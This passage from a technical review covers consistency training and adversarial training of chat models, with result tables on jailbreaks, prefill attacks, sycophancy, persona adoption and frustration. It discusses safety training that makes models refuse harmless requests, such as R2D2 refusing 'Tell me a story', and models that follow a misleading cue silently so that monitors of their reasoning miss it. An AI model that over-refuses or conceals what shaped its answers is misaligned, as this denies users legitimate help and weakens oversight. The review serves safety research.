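| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT clearly taught Gemini something about which requests are harmful. Averaged over the two tests of each kind, it cut attack success by 90%, from 57.5% to 5.7%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell by a fifth, from 93.8% to 75.5%. Refusing nine prompts in ten at random would have cut attack success by about as much, but Gemini would then have answered only about 9% of the harmless requests.

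Compliance fell by 25 percentage points on WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style prompts and by 12 on XSTest's plain questions. This suggests Gemini had partly learned to refuse prompts because of their jailbreak-style wording.

The Gemma results show that the loss can be smaller. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, then the average share of harmless requests answered.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
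|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% / 82.5% | 19.4% / 81.6% | 9.5% / 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% / 83.9% | 19.1% / 85.4% | 10.5% / 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 57.8% / 94.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 47.5% / 97.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 38.1% / 88.3% | 5.7% / 75.5% |

With BCT, the share of harmless requests that the Gemma models answered fell by less than five points. BCT also stopped a smaller share of attacks than it did on Gemini, so a milder training setting may explain some of the difference. ACT worked well on both Gemma 2 models but much less well on the newer ones. It slightly increased the share of harmless requests answered on three of the four Gemma models, although it trained them only on harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT produces a detector that misses many unsafe prompts but rarely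 flags a harmless one.

After BCT, Gemini mostly declined outright, while after ACT it more often explained its refusal or stayed in character without giving useful instructions. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Training Gemini with both losses gave 6.6% attack success and 75.7% compliance, about the same as BCT alone, possibly because the BCT gradient was much larger. In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall.

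### Sycophancy and stale data

In the sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained the models to give the same answer to a question whether or not the user suggested one. They measured both sycophancy and general ability on MMLU, with and without a suggestion.

| Model and training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 67.8% | 81.4% |
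| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts on most models, with little change in MMLU accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, so it had less room to improve.

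According to the paper, the training suggestions always pointed to a wrong answer, while Chua and colleagues used suggestions that pointed to a random one. A model could therefore score well by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the test can't detect this because its suggestions are wrong too.

The row for GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses is relevant to one of the main arguments for consistency training, which is that stored training responses can become stale. Developers often reuse these responses, but their rules for the model may have changed since, or the responses may come from a weaker model. BCT avoids outdated rules by design, as long as the current model follows the new rules on clean prompts. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether it also prevents a loss of ability.

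Training Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered its MMLU score by 24 points. In the jailbreak experiment, though, training on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave an average attack success rate of 12.6% and an average compliance rate of 85.1%. The resulting model was somewhat less safe than the BCT model but considerably more helpful, and its harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness was slightly higher (0.86 compared with 0.84). On Gemma 3 27B, training on the older model's refusals instead gave a safer but less helpful model than BCT did. After jailbreak training, MMLU scores were lower with the older refusals than with BCT on all three models tested, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

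Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to cause harm. The type of response probably matters too. When a new model trains on a weaker model's answers to exam questions, it learns to imitate that model's reasoning, but a refusal contains little reasoning to imitate.

### How certain the cost is

The over-refusal tests were small, so the drop on XSTest is only about ten prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after BCT overlap. The drop on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance, because the interval was 64.4% to 81.7% after training, while its lower bound before training was 95.2%. BCT and ACT differ by only three prompts on XSTest, so the evidence that ACT causes fewer refusals than BCT on Gemini comes almost entirely from WildJailbreak.

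The judge's verdicts add some uncertainty to the results. The researchers checked 104 of its verdicts on harmless prompts and agreed with 79%, though they had deliberately picked difficult cases. Both tests use only requests that look harmful, so they don't show how often the trained model would refuse in ordinary use.

Choosing runs by the harmonic mean of safety (s) and helpfulness (h), 2sh/(s + h), also affected the result. A small gain in safety raises this mean (h/s)² times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, or nearly five times as much at the untrained Gemini's test scores of 0.425 for safety and 0.938 for helpfulness. The rule therefore favours strong settings until the two scores are about equal, and Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the lost helpfulness to it. A developer who cared more about harmless requests could have picked a milder run than the one that produced the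 75.5%.

BCT may also have reduced Gemini's general ability. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU. The paper doesn't report an untrained score for this experiment, but the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments. If the test conditions were the same, BCT lowered the score by about five points. In the same comparison, the two Gemma 3 models' scores did not drop.

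A later replication, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), found much larger capability losses when it applied BCT to three open models using 100 harmful requests. BCT cut attack success on a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 4%. But on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 90.6% to 6.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 80.8% to 57.4%. Qwen3-4B lost little mathematical ability, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 84.3% to 45.3%.

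BCT probably harms a model's capabilities less in general than these figures suggest. Han and colleagues trained for five to nine passes over their small dataset, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass over about ten times as many pairs. The two models that lost the most mathematical ability also reason at length before answering, and repeated training on refusals may disrupt that reasoning. Still, the results show that a badly damaged model can have a low attack success rate.

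### Why refusal-only pairs can teach refusal itself

Every jailbreak pair in BCT has a refusal as its target, so a model can fit the training data equally well by ignoring the wrapper, by treating the wrapper as a reason to refuse, or by refusing more requests of every kind.

Consider a simple model with invented numbers, in which the log-odds of refusal are the sum of four weights: a base of −4, +7 if the request is harmful, 0 if it has a wrapper, and −5 if both are true. The last weight represents the jailbreak. Before training, the model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time without the wrapper and 12% of the time with it.

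BCT trains on wrapped harmful requests. All four weights apply to these requests, so each gradient step raises the weights equally. Raising the refusal rate on these requests to 95% requires a total increase of 5, or 1.25 per weight. The ideal solution would instead raise only the jailbreak weight, from −5 to 0. The last column of the table shows the result when a retain set of harmless prompts, with and without wrappers, keeps the base and wrapper weights at their original values.

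| Prompt | Refused before training | After refusal-only training | With a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, clean | 95% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Harmful, wrapped | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless, clean | 1.8% | 6% | 1.8% |
| Harmless, wrapped | 1.8% | 18% | 1.8% |

Refusal-only training increases refusals of harmless prompts, especially wrapped ones. Gemini's results show the same pattern. A real network has far more ways to fit the data, and its initial abilities make some of them easier to learn. That may be why the Gemma models lost so little helpfulness.

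The sycophancy pairs have less of this problem. Their targets are answers to many different questions, so no single response fits them all, and a model has to keep solving the questions to match the targets.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals spread to the harmless parts of training prompts. The researchers rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep everything else, turning a question about breaking into a filing cabinet into one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on only harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all the rewritten prompts, and 96.4% of looser rewrites that left out several of the original details. The effect is probably stronger than in BCT, because this model had to learn refusal from scratch, from responses it had not generated.

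### Adding harmless prompts to the training data

Irpan and colleagues left out harmless data to compare the methods in isolation. They note that developers normally include harmless prompts that look harmful, and they expect that "appropriate data mixing would address over-refusals". Later experiments on similar training methods partly support this expectation.

The choice of harmless training data strongly affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues added general instructions, their Llama model still refused 71.4% of the rewritten prompts. In a broader comparison, they trained it with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless prompts rewritten from the harmful training data. The model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems and 99.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts when trained with the general instructions, compared with 1.0% and 59.2%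 when trained with the rewritten prompts. Using the rewritten prompts instead of the general instructions raised attack success on three tests from at most 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%, still far below the untrained model's 80% or more.

Harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers would be the closest match to BCT's training prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested such data with a method based on BCT. They sampled 64 responses to each jailbreak prompt, kept the prompts that sometimes worked, and fine-tuned the model on one of its own safe responses to each one. The anchor is the model's better behaviour on the wrapped prompt, so the method needs no clean prompt.

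The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. "Hardest" means the half of the jailbreak prompts that had worked most often. The mixed runs added an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

| Training data | Attack success | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
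| Hardest jailbreaks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |

Mixing removed more than half of the added refusals of jailbreak-style prompts, but also about a third of the safety gain. With randomly chosen jailbreaks, the model refused no more of these prompts than one trained only on plain harmless data, but it kept less than half of the original safety gain. Mixing worked less well on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, where training on the hardest jailbreaks raised refusals of jailbreak-style prompts from 14.3% to 90.0% and mixing lowered them only to 66.2%.

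The WildJailbreak experiment described in the first section went better, as the model trained with harmless counterparts refused very few such prompts. That run combined the counterparts with a large set of general instructions, while Gupta and colleagues used only a few thousand prompts in total. Mixing in harmless prompts therefore seems to help, as expected, but an equal number of them may not be enough.

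Mixing also can't correct a bad anchor, which Irpan and colleagues avoided by filtering. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports that consistency training generally made sycophancy worse in models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave.

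## Matching internal states or answer rates instead of words

BCT trains a model to reproduce particular words, and ACT trains it to reproduce its own activations. Two studies from June 2026 used different targets. Gautam and colleagues matched other internal states and also tried consistency training against threats besides sycophancy and jailbreaks. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, by Imran, Gupta and colleagues, matched only how often a model gives a certain kind of answer. In both studies, some targets caused harm that tests of general ability barely detected.

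### MLP states and attention weights

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the MLP's intermediate values,

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Here x is a token's representation entering the MLP, W_gate and W_up are weight matrices, SiLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The loss is the cosine distance between the wrapped-prompt values h̃ and the clean-prompt values h,

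L = E[ 1 − (h̃ · h) / (‖h̃‖ ‖h‖) ]

averaged over layers and the tokens that both prompts share. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0.04 between (3, 4) and (4, 3), and zero between (3, 4) and (6, 8).

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention weights instead. For any token, the weights of one attention head add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution A over the tokens it draws on. The loss is

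L = E[ JS( A_clean, A_wrapped ) ]

averaged over layers, heads and tokens.

Both methods use the frozen base model as the reference. Gautam and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the attention matrices. They computed the clean-prompt values with the adapter off, which leaves the original model, and the wrapped-prompt values with it on. The MLP weights stay fixed, so MLPCT can change an MLP's values only by changing its inputs.

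### Comparing distances

Jensen-Shannon divergence is suitable for comparing attention because it stays finite when wrapped prompts contain tokens that clean prompts lack. For example, a token in the clean prompt might split its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words. In the wrapped prompt, 0.4 of its attention might go to jailbreak text, leaving 0.42 and 0.18 for the two words. KL(wrapped || clean) is then infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.16.

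Gautam and colleagues compared seven attention losses over 5,000 training steps. Losses based on squared error ran into the hundreds, and one that compared attention outputs grew exponentially in later layers. Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed near 0.01 and gave the smoothest training. The comparison covered only training stability, so it doesn't show that Jensen-Shannon divergence balances safety and helpfulness better.

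For MLPCT, they did compare effects on behaviour. On Gemma 3 4B, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer initially made that answer 53 percentage points more likely. Training with cosine distance cut this to 7 points, squared error to 16, and squared error between vectors scaled to length 1 to only 36. Gautam and colleagues blame the poor last result on the loss of information about magnitude. But cosine distance discards magnitude too, and for vectors u and v of length 1,

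‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

The two losses therefore differ only by a constant factor. The gap in results probably comes from the scale of the loss or the implementation, since every run used the same learning rate.

Another experiment added a reverse KL penalty on general text to AttCT. Suggestions moved answers on a held-out test by 2.3 points without the penalty, 10.2 points with a small penalty, and 27.9 points with a large one. The researchers had added the penalty to fix incoherent output, but the incoherence turned out to come from an unrelated bug.

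### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

The table averages results over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The first column gives the effect of a user's suggestion as a share of its effect before training. The second gives the sycophancy rate on a set of questions from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| Training | Effect of suggestions remaining | Anthropic sycophancy test | Attack success, ClearHarm |
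|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 78% | 36% |
| ACT | 4% | 80% | Not tested |
| MLPCT | 19% | 84% | 37% |
| AttCT | 2% | 84% | 27% |

Internal matching nearly removed the effect of suggested answers but left the models highly sycophantic on Anthropic's questions. They had learned to ignore one kind of cue more than they had learned to stop agreeing with users.

BCT did not reduce jailbreaks here, although it had worked well for Irpan and colleagues. One likely reason is that filtering left little data, only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model. AttCT did better on average, but its effect varied by model: it cut attack success from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything.

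### Prefilled answers

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Matching internal states provides almost no training signal against this attack. A token's internal states don't depend on later tokens, so adding a prefill after the request leaves the request's internal states unchanged, and the loss starts at zero.

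BCT can act on the prefilled words. Gautam and colleagues recorded the base model's probabilities for the first word of its answer to the plain request. They trained the model to give those same probabilities after every word of the prefill, so that it could start refusing at any point. They also included a little ordinary refusal training.

The score is the number of percentage points by which the prefill raised the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. BCT reduced it from 52 to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to zero on Gemma 3 27B. AttCT reduced it to 46 on Llama and left it at 36 on Gemma, while ACT reduced it to 50 on Llama but raised it to 80 on Gemma. A score of zero means only that the prefill made no difference, so a model that refused every request would also score zero.

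ACT also reduced Llama's MMLU score from 59.4% to 50.6%, while BCT reduced it only to 58.6%. Training on a badly chosen target can therefore make a model less capable without giving it any protection.

### Adopted personas

A list of harmless facts about someone, such as their birthplace and hobbies, can lead a model to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, plus 200 general instructions. They tested it on 24 harmful personas and 20 benign ones, including Einstein and Rosa Parks. A judge scored its answers to two moral questions for safety, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results with 32 facts in the prompt.

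| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Safety score, harmful | Benign personas adopted | Safety score, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona but lowered the safety score of its answers when the facts described a benign person. BCT avoided that drop but also stopped the model from adopting benign personas, which might make it less useful to a teacher who wanted it to play Einstein. Training on facts about Gandhi gave the same results as training on facts about Hitler, which suggests that BCT taught the model to reject personas in general.

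The perfect BCT scores are also less impressive than they look. The training data included the test questions, so only the personas were new.

### Repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that Gemma and Gemini models express distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues extended this test to 20 turns and had a judge score each response for frustration from 0 to 10. They then used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly partway through these conversations. The training target was usually the base model's response to the original question, sometimes rewritten by another model to fit the tone.

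By turn 20, 62% of the untrained model's responses to ordinary prompts and 89% of its responses to mathematics puzzles scored at least 5. BCT cut both figures to zero. With the three internal methods, the figures were 85–90% for ordinary prompts and 87–95% for mathematics puzzles.

Matching internal states probably failed because the clean prompt contained only the original question. The earlier answers and rejections had no counterparts in it, and many internal states could therefore satisfy the loss without producing a calm response.

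Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, consider it "bad" training if a model only learns to stop expressing frustration. A low frustration score doesn't show whether the model changed more deeply than that, because the score measures only what the model writes.

### Conditional misalignment

BCT can also fix a side effect of inoculation prompting, another safety method. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it misbehave more broadly. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction describing the bad trait to the training data. The trained model behaves well without this instruction but misbehaves when a user or developer adds it back, a problem known as conditional misalignment.

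When the instruction was restored, three models trained on the extreme-sports data gave misaligned responses 29–40% of the time. Gautam and colleagues sampled 200 responses from each model without the instruction, then trained the model to give the same responses with the instruction present. This reduced misaligned responses to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead eliminated only some of them.

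The improvement extended to paraphrases of the instruction and to indirect role-play prompts, which produced misaligned responses at most 3% of the time. Prompts that openly told the model to be malicious were the main exception. The experiment didn't test whether the models became worse at following legitimate instructions from developers.

BCT worked here because the models already behaved well without the instruction. Africa and Mani tested consistency training on models without this advantage.

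### Transfer between threats

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training a model against one threat changed its response to others. They used only Gemma 3 27B, and Gautam, Shah and colleagues say in a blog post that they "cherry-picked" the strongest runs, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

BCT on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, meaning that a user's suggestion had less than half its original effect. BCT on sycophancy reduced the ratio only to about 0.66 on this model. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks and suggested answers both pressure the model with misleading context, so resistance to one carries over to the other. But attack success on ClearHarm barely changed after the jailbreak training, going from 49% to 51%, so it is unclear what the model learned from the jailbreaks.

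The paper's main text probably mislabels one result. It reports that BCT against frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87, and suggests that a model trained to stay calm and keep engaging may also engage with dangerous requests. But the appendix gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would make the change a large safety gain. Shah, in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, also reports that the model refused 49% of attacks before training and 87% afterwards.

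Comparisons in the appendix support this reading. Ordinary instruction training raised refusals to 65%, so about 40% of the apparent gain may have come from fine-tuning in general. Frustration training with the three internal methods lowered refusals to 34–39%, which is a real safety loss.

Another test gives better evidence that BCT against frustration can do harm. When facts about a harmful persona came after the question, BCT reduced the model's average safety score from 77.8 to 48.0, while ordinary instruction training reduced it only to 67.8. Shah's earlier post reported no significant change in this test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the facts came before the question, BCT raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5.

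The frustration-trained model also became more easily swayed by bad arguments, whose effect on its answers rose by 14 points. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in a certain way as well as to ignore certain text. Calm cooperation works well when a user says only "try again", but it can be harmful when the user offers a misleading argument or asks the model to play a dictator.

At a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT moved activations in similar directions, while BCT moved them in a nearly unrelated direction. This may partly explain why the three internal methods failed in much the same way on frustration. It fits the persona results less well, because MLPCT stopped adoption completely and AttCT stopped only about half of it.

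### What the ability tests missed

Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training preserves general ability. They report in the main text that every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of answer quality in conversations, but their detailed results show larger changes. The base Gemma 3 27B model scored 78.6% on MMLU. After frustration training, it scored 77.5% with BCT and 74.3–74.9% with the internal methods. Its MT-Bench score fell from 9.48 to between 9.10 and 9.26. Ordinary instruction training also lowered its MMLU score to 74.8%, so the consistency losses may not have caused most of the decline.

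In a separate test of mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy, both Gemma models had the same average as before training, to three decimal places, in all eight runs per model. Their MMLU scores did change after sycophancy training, so the separate test may have been run on the untrained models by mistake.

Even reliable ability scores would not reflect many of the harms. AttCT raised attack success on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%, but the model's average on the separate check fell only from 63.7% to 63.5%. Gautam and colleagues also do not report a standard test of over-refusal for their trained models.

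### The rate-matching reward

BCT can also make a model less likely to disclose what influenced its answer. If a user suggests answer B, a useful response might mention the suggestion before rejecting it. The clean-prompt response can't mention a suggestion that wasn't there, so BCT trains the model not to mention it either. This does no harm if the model also ignores the suggestion. But the model may learn to follow the suggestion silently, which Imran and colleagues call obfuscation. Anyone monitoring its written reasoning would then have less evidence that the suggestion had changed its answer.

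Their alternative, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning to match only the rate of a chosen outcome. Let T be 1 if a response has that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. In the experiments, the outcome was choosing the answer favoured by a misleading cue. The model generates 128 responses to each version of a question. If p is the rate of the outcome on the wrapped prompt and p_ref is the rate on the clean prompt, each wrapped-prompt response receives the reward

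r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model chooses the favoured answer 70% of the time with the cue and 30% without it. The rewards are

- −(0.7 − 0.3)(1 − 0.7) = −0.12 for a response that chooses it
- −(0.7 − 0.3)(0 − 0.7) = +0.28 for a response that doesn't.

The average reward is zero, but the favoured answer's reward is below average, so training makes that answer less likely. If the rate with the cue fell below 30%, the signs of the rewards would reverse. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

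Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction of E[ r ∇ ln π(y) ]. Since E[ ∇ ln π(y) ] is zero and E[ T ∇ ln π(y) ] is ∇p, this direction is

−(p − p_ref) ∇p

which is the direction that most quickly reduces ½(p − p_ref)² when p_ref is constant. RMCT therefore uses half the squared difference between two rates as its distance. Sampling adds a small error, and the training algorithm rescales the rewards. The anchor is the current model's clean-prompt rate, so it can drift during training, although a KL penalty limits this.

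Rate matching and forward KL would rank the two models in the first section's example differently. The anchor gave a harmful answer 5% of the time, Model A 3% and Model B 40%. With harmful answers as the outcome, the rate-matching loss is 0.0002 for A and 0.061 for B. Rate matching strongly favours A, the safer model, and does not penalise A's reduced variety. Imran and colleagues have not yet tested RMCT on jailbreaks.

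### Following cues and mentioning them

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on six kinds of cue, using difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They measured how often a model switched to the answer the cue favoured, and how often it mentioned the cue when it switched.

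| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | gpt-oss, BCT | gpt-oss, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the favoured answer, trained cue | Large fall | Smaller fall | Large fall | Smaller fall |
| Switches to the favoured answer, average of new cues | Fall | Similar fall | No significant change | Fall |
| Mentions of the cue, trained cue | Large fall | No significant fall | Large fall | Fall |
| Mentions of the cue, average of new cues | Large fall | No significant fall | Large fall | Rise |

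BCT reduced cue-following more than RMCT on the trained cue, but RMCT did at least as well on new cues. BCT's poor average on gpt-oss came mainly from conversations in which the researchers had planted a wrong earlier answer. After BCT, the model was more likely to stick to that answer.

With BCT, both models mentioned cues much less often, even when the cues had changed their answers. A control trained on the model's own responses to unaltered questions did not show this drop, so the consistency objective probably caused it.

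Models sometimes switch answers by chance, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference in how often responses mention the cue. Once training weakens a cue's influence, chance switches make up more of the remaining cases, and responses in those cases may mention the cue less often. However, RMCT reduced switching on Llama by about as much for new cues, without a similar drop in mentions.

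An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the changes in accuracy on questions without cues were all within the margin of error. Llama's accuracy was 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after RMCT. For gpt-oss, the figures were 11%, 14% and 10%.

RMCT needed far fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It used 64 questions, with 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 responses in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them general instructions, so RMCT processed about four times as many responses.

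Imran and colleagues caution that they tested only two fairly small models on multiple-choice questions. They also counted indirect references to a cue as mentions, and a monitor that didn't know what to look for might miss some of these. If mentioning a cue and following it almost always occur together, rewarding only the final answer can still discourage mentions. This may be why gpt-oss mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT.

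Neither method necessarily teaches a model which cues deserve attention. For example, a model trained to disregard every suggestion might disregard a user who correctly points out its mistake. A later paper on the subject is titled *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026).

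## Adversarial training of chat models: from embedding noise to generated prompts

BCT trains a model on jailbreak wrappers that researchers collected beforehand, so an attacker can look for wording outside that collection. Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to the prompt during training, as TRADES does for images. For chat models, these changes range from small shifts in the numbers that represent each word to whole prompts written by another model. Widening the search stops more attacks, but most of these methods also make the model refuse many more harmless questions, while its MMLU score barely changes.

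### From labels to refusals

An image has one correct label, and adversarial training looks for the change that most increases the classifier's loss on that label. A chat model has countless possible responses. Making one harmful text less likely may only make another harmful text more likely, so the loss also has to specify what the model should write instead. Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, introduced a loss with three parts, which several later papers write as

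L = −ln p(refusal | x + δ) + ln p(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln p(good answer | u)

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the perturbation, and u is a harmless prompt from a retain set. The search picks the δ that makes one specific harmful answer most likely. The first term, the toward loss, then pushes the model toward a refusal, and the second, the away loss, pushes it away from that harmful answer. The last term, the utility loss, is ordinary cross-entropy on harmless conversations. Mazeika and colleagues needed it to stop the model from refusing everything.

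In this form, the away loss easily dominates the other terms. Raising the probability of a refusal from 90% to 100% reduces the loss by only 0.11, but lowering the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces it by 13.8, even though the answer would almost never appear at either probability.

### Continuous adversarial training

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, which shares its base model with the open chat model Zephyr 7B. Their away loss was −ln(1 − p(harmful answer)), which hardly changes once the harmful answer is unlikely. They perturbed each request by adding a string of tokens, which took a long search to find. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced these strings with noise in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. These numbers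 can change smoothly, so a gradient shows which way to move them, as it does for pixels. Ten steps were enough, and training needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts each token's embedding by at most a small fraction of the average embedding's length. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type them as a prompt. CAT always trains the model to refuse with "Sorry, I can't do that", whereas BCT trains it to give its own response to the clean prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues included seven harmless examples for every harmful one. They also set a cut-off for the toward and away losses, past which further improvement hardly counts, because models with an extreme away loss stopped answering harmless requests. When they tried Mazeika and colleagues' away loss instead, they found no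 model that was both robust and useful.

Training with embedding noise also protected models against some attacks written in real text. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5%. But prompts rewritten by another language model still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. A small region of embedding space around the original request evidently doesn't include every rewording of it.

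### An anchor in place of a retain set

Xhonneux and colleagues also developed CAPO, a variant that compares the model with its starting version and uses no harmless data. Let m(x) be the model's preference for refusing,

m(x) = ln p(refusal | x) − ln p(harmful answer | x)

and let m₀ be the same quantity for the starting model. CAPO minimizes

( m(x + δ) − m₀(x) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.25, the target odds of refusal under attack are about 7.4 times the starting model's odds on the clean prompt, a difference of 2 in log-odds. The loss rises again beyond this target, so CAPO doesn't reward making refusals ever more likely. But the loss uses no harmless prompts, so it protects helpfulness only indirectly.

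The starting model receives the request without the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed its input too, training became unstable. They suspect that its probabilities on the unperturbed request work better because those are already close to the desired ones.

For example, suppose the starting model's log-probability for the refusal is 10 higher than for the harmful answer on the clean prompt, but 5 lower under attack. With a clean anchor, the target difference is 10 + 2 = 12. With a perturbed anchor, it is −5 + 2 = −3, so a model trained to match it exactly would still be about 20 times as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal.

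The results for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, favour CAPO:

| Training | Optimized suffixes succeed | Rewritten prompts succeed | Simple harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
| CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |

CAPO did not have this advantage on Gemma 2B. The model answered every harmless request after training with either method, and CAT stopped more of the optimized suffixes. Each figure for attacks and harmless requests comes from only 40 prompts.

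The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same preference loss but without the perturbations, the success rate of optimized suffixes fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Varying the strength of the training, through β and the size of the noise, produced Gemma models ranging from very robust but useless to slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack.

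### Refusing to tell a story

R2D2 looked capable on standard tests, scoring 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3%. But it answered only 42.5% of the 40 simple harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful training prompts were blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that grammatical form. Polite phrasing also got it to comply with some harmful requests it otherwise refused.

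MMLU scores didn't show this partly because researchers usually run the test without a chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. Chat models normally receive prompts inside this template, so a model that refuses in conversation may still answer normally on the test. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template, R2D2 refused 308 of them. Zephyr refused none before continuous training and 217 after it, so the newer method led to fewer refusals than R2D2 but did not eliminate them.

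*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on accuracy. Adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, while the score of Zephyr without adversarial training fell by less than a percentage point.

### Which retain loss works better

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the noise deeper into the network. Their method, latent adversarial training (LAT), perturbs the residual stream at several layers, usually four. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so noise there may reach the parts of the network that produce harmful behaviour.

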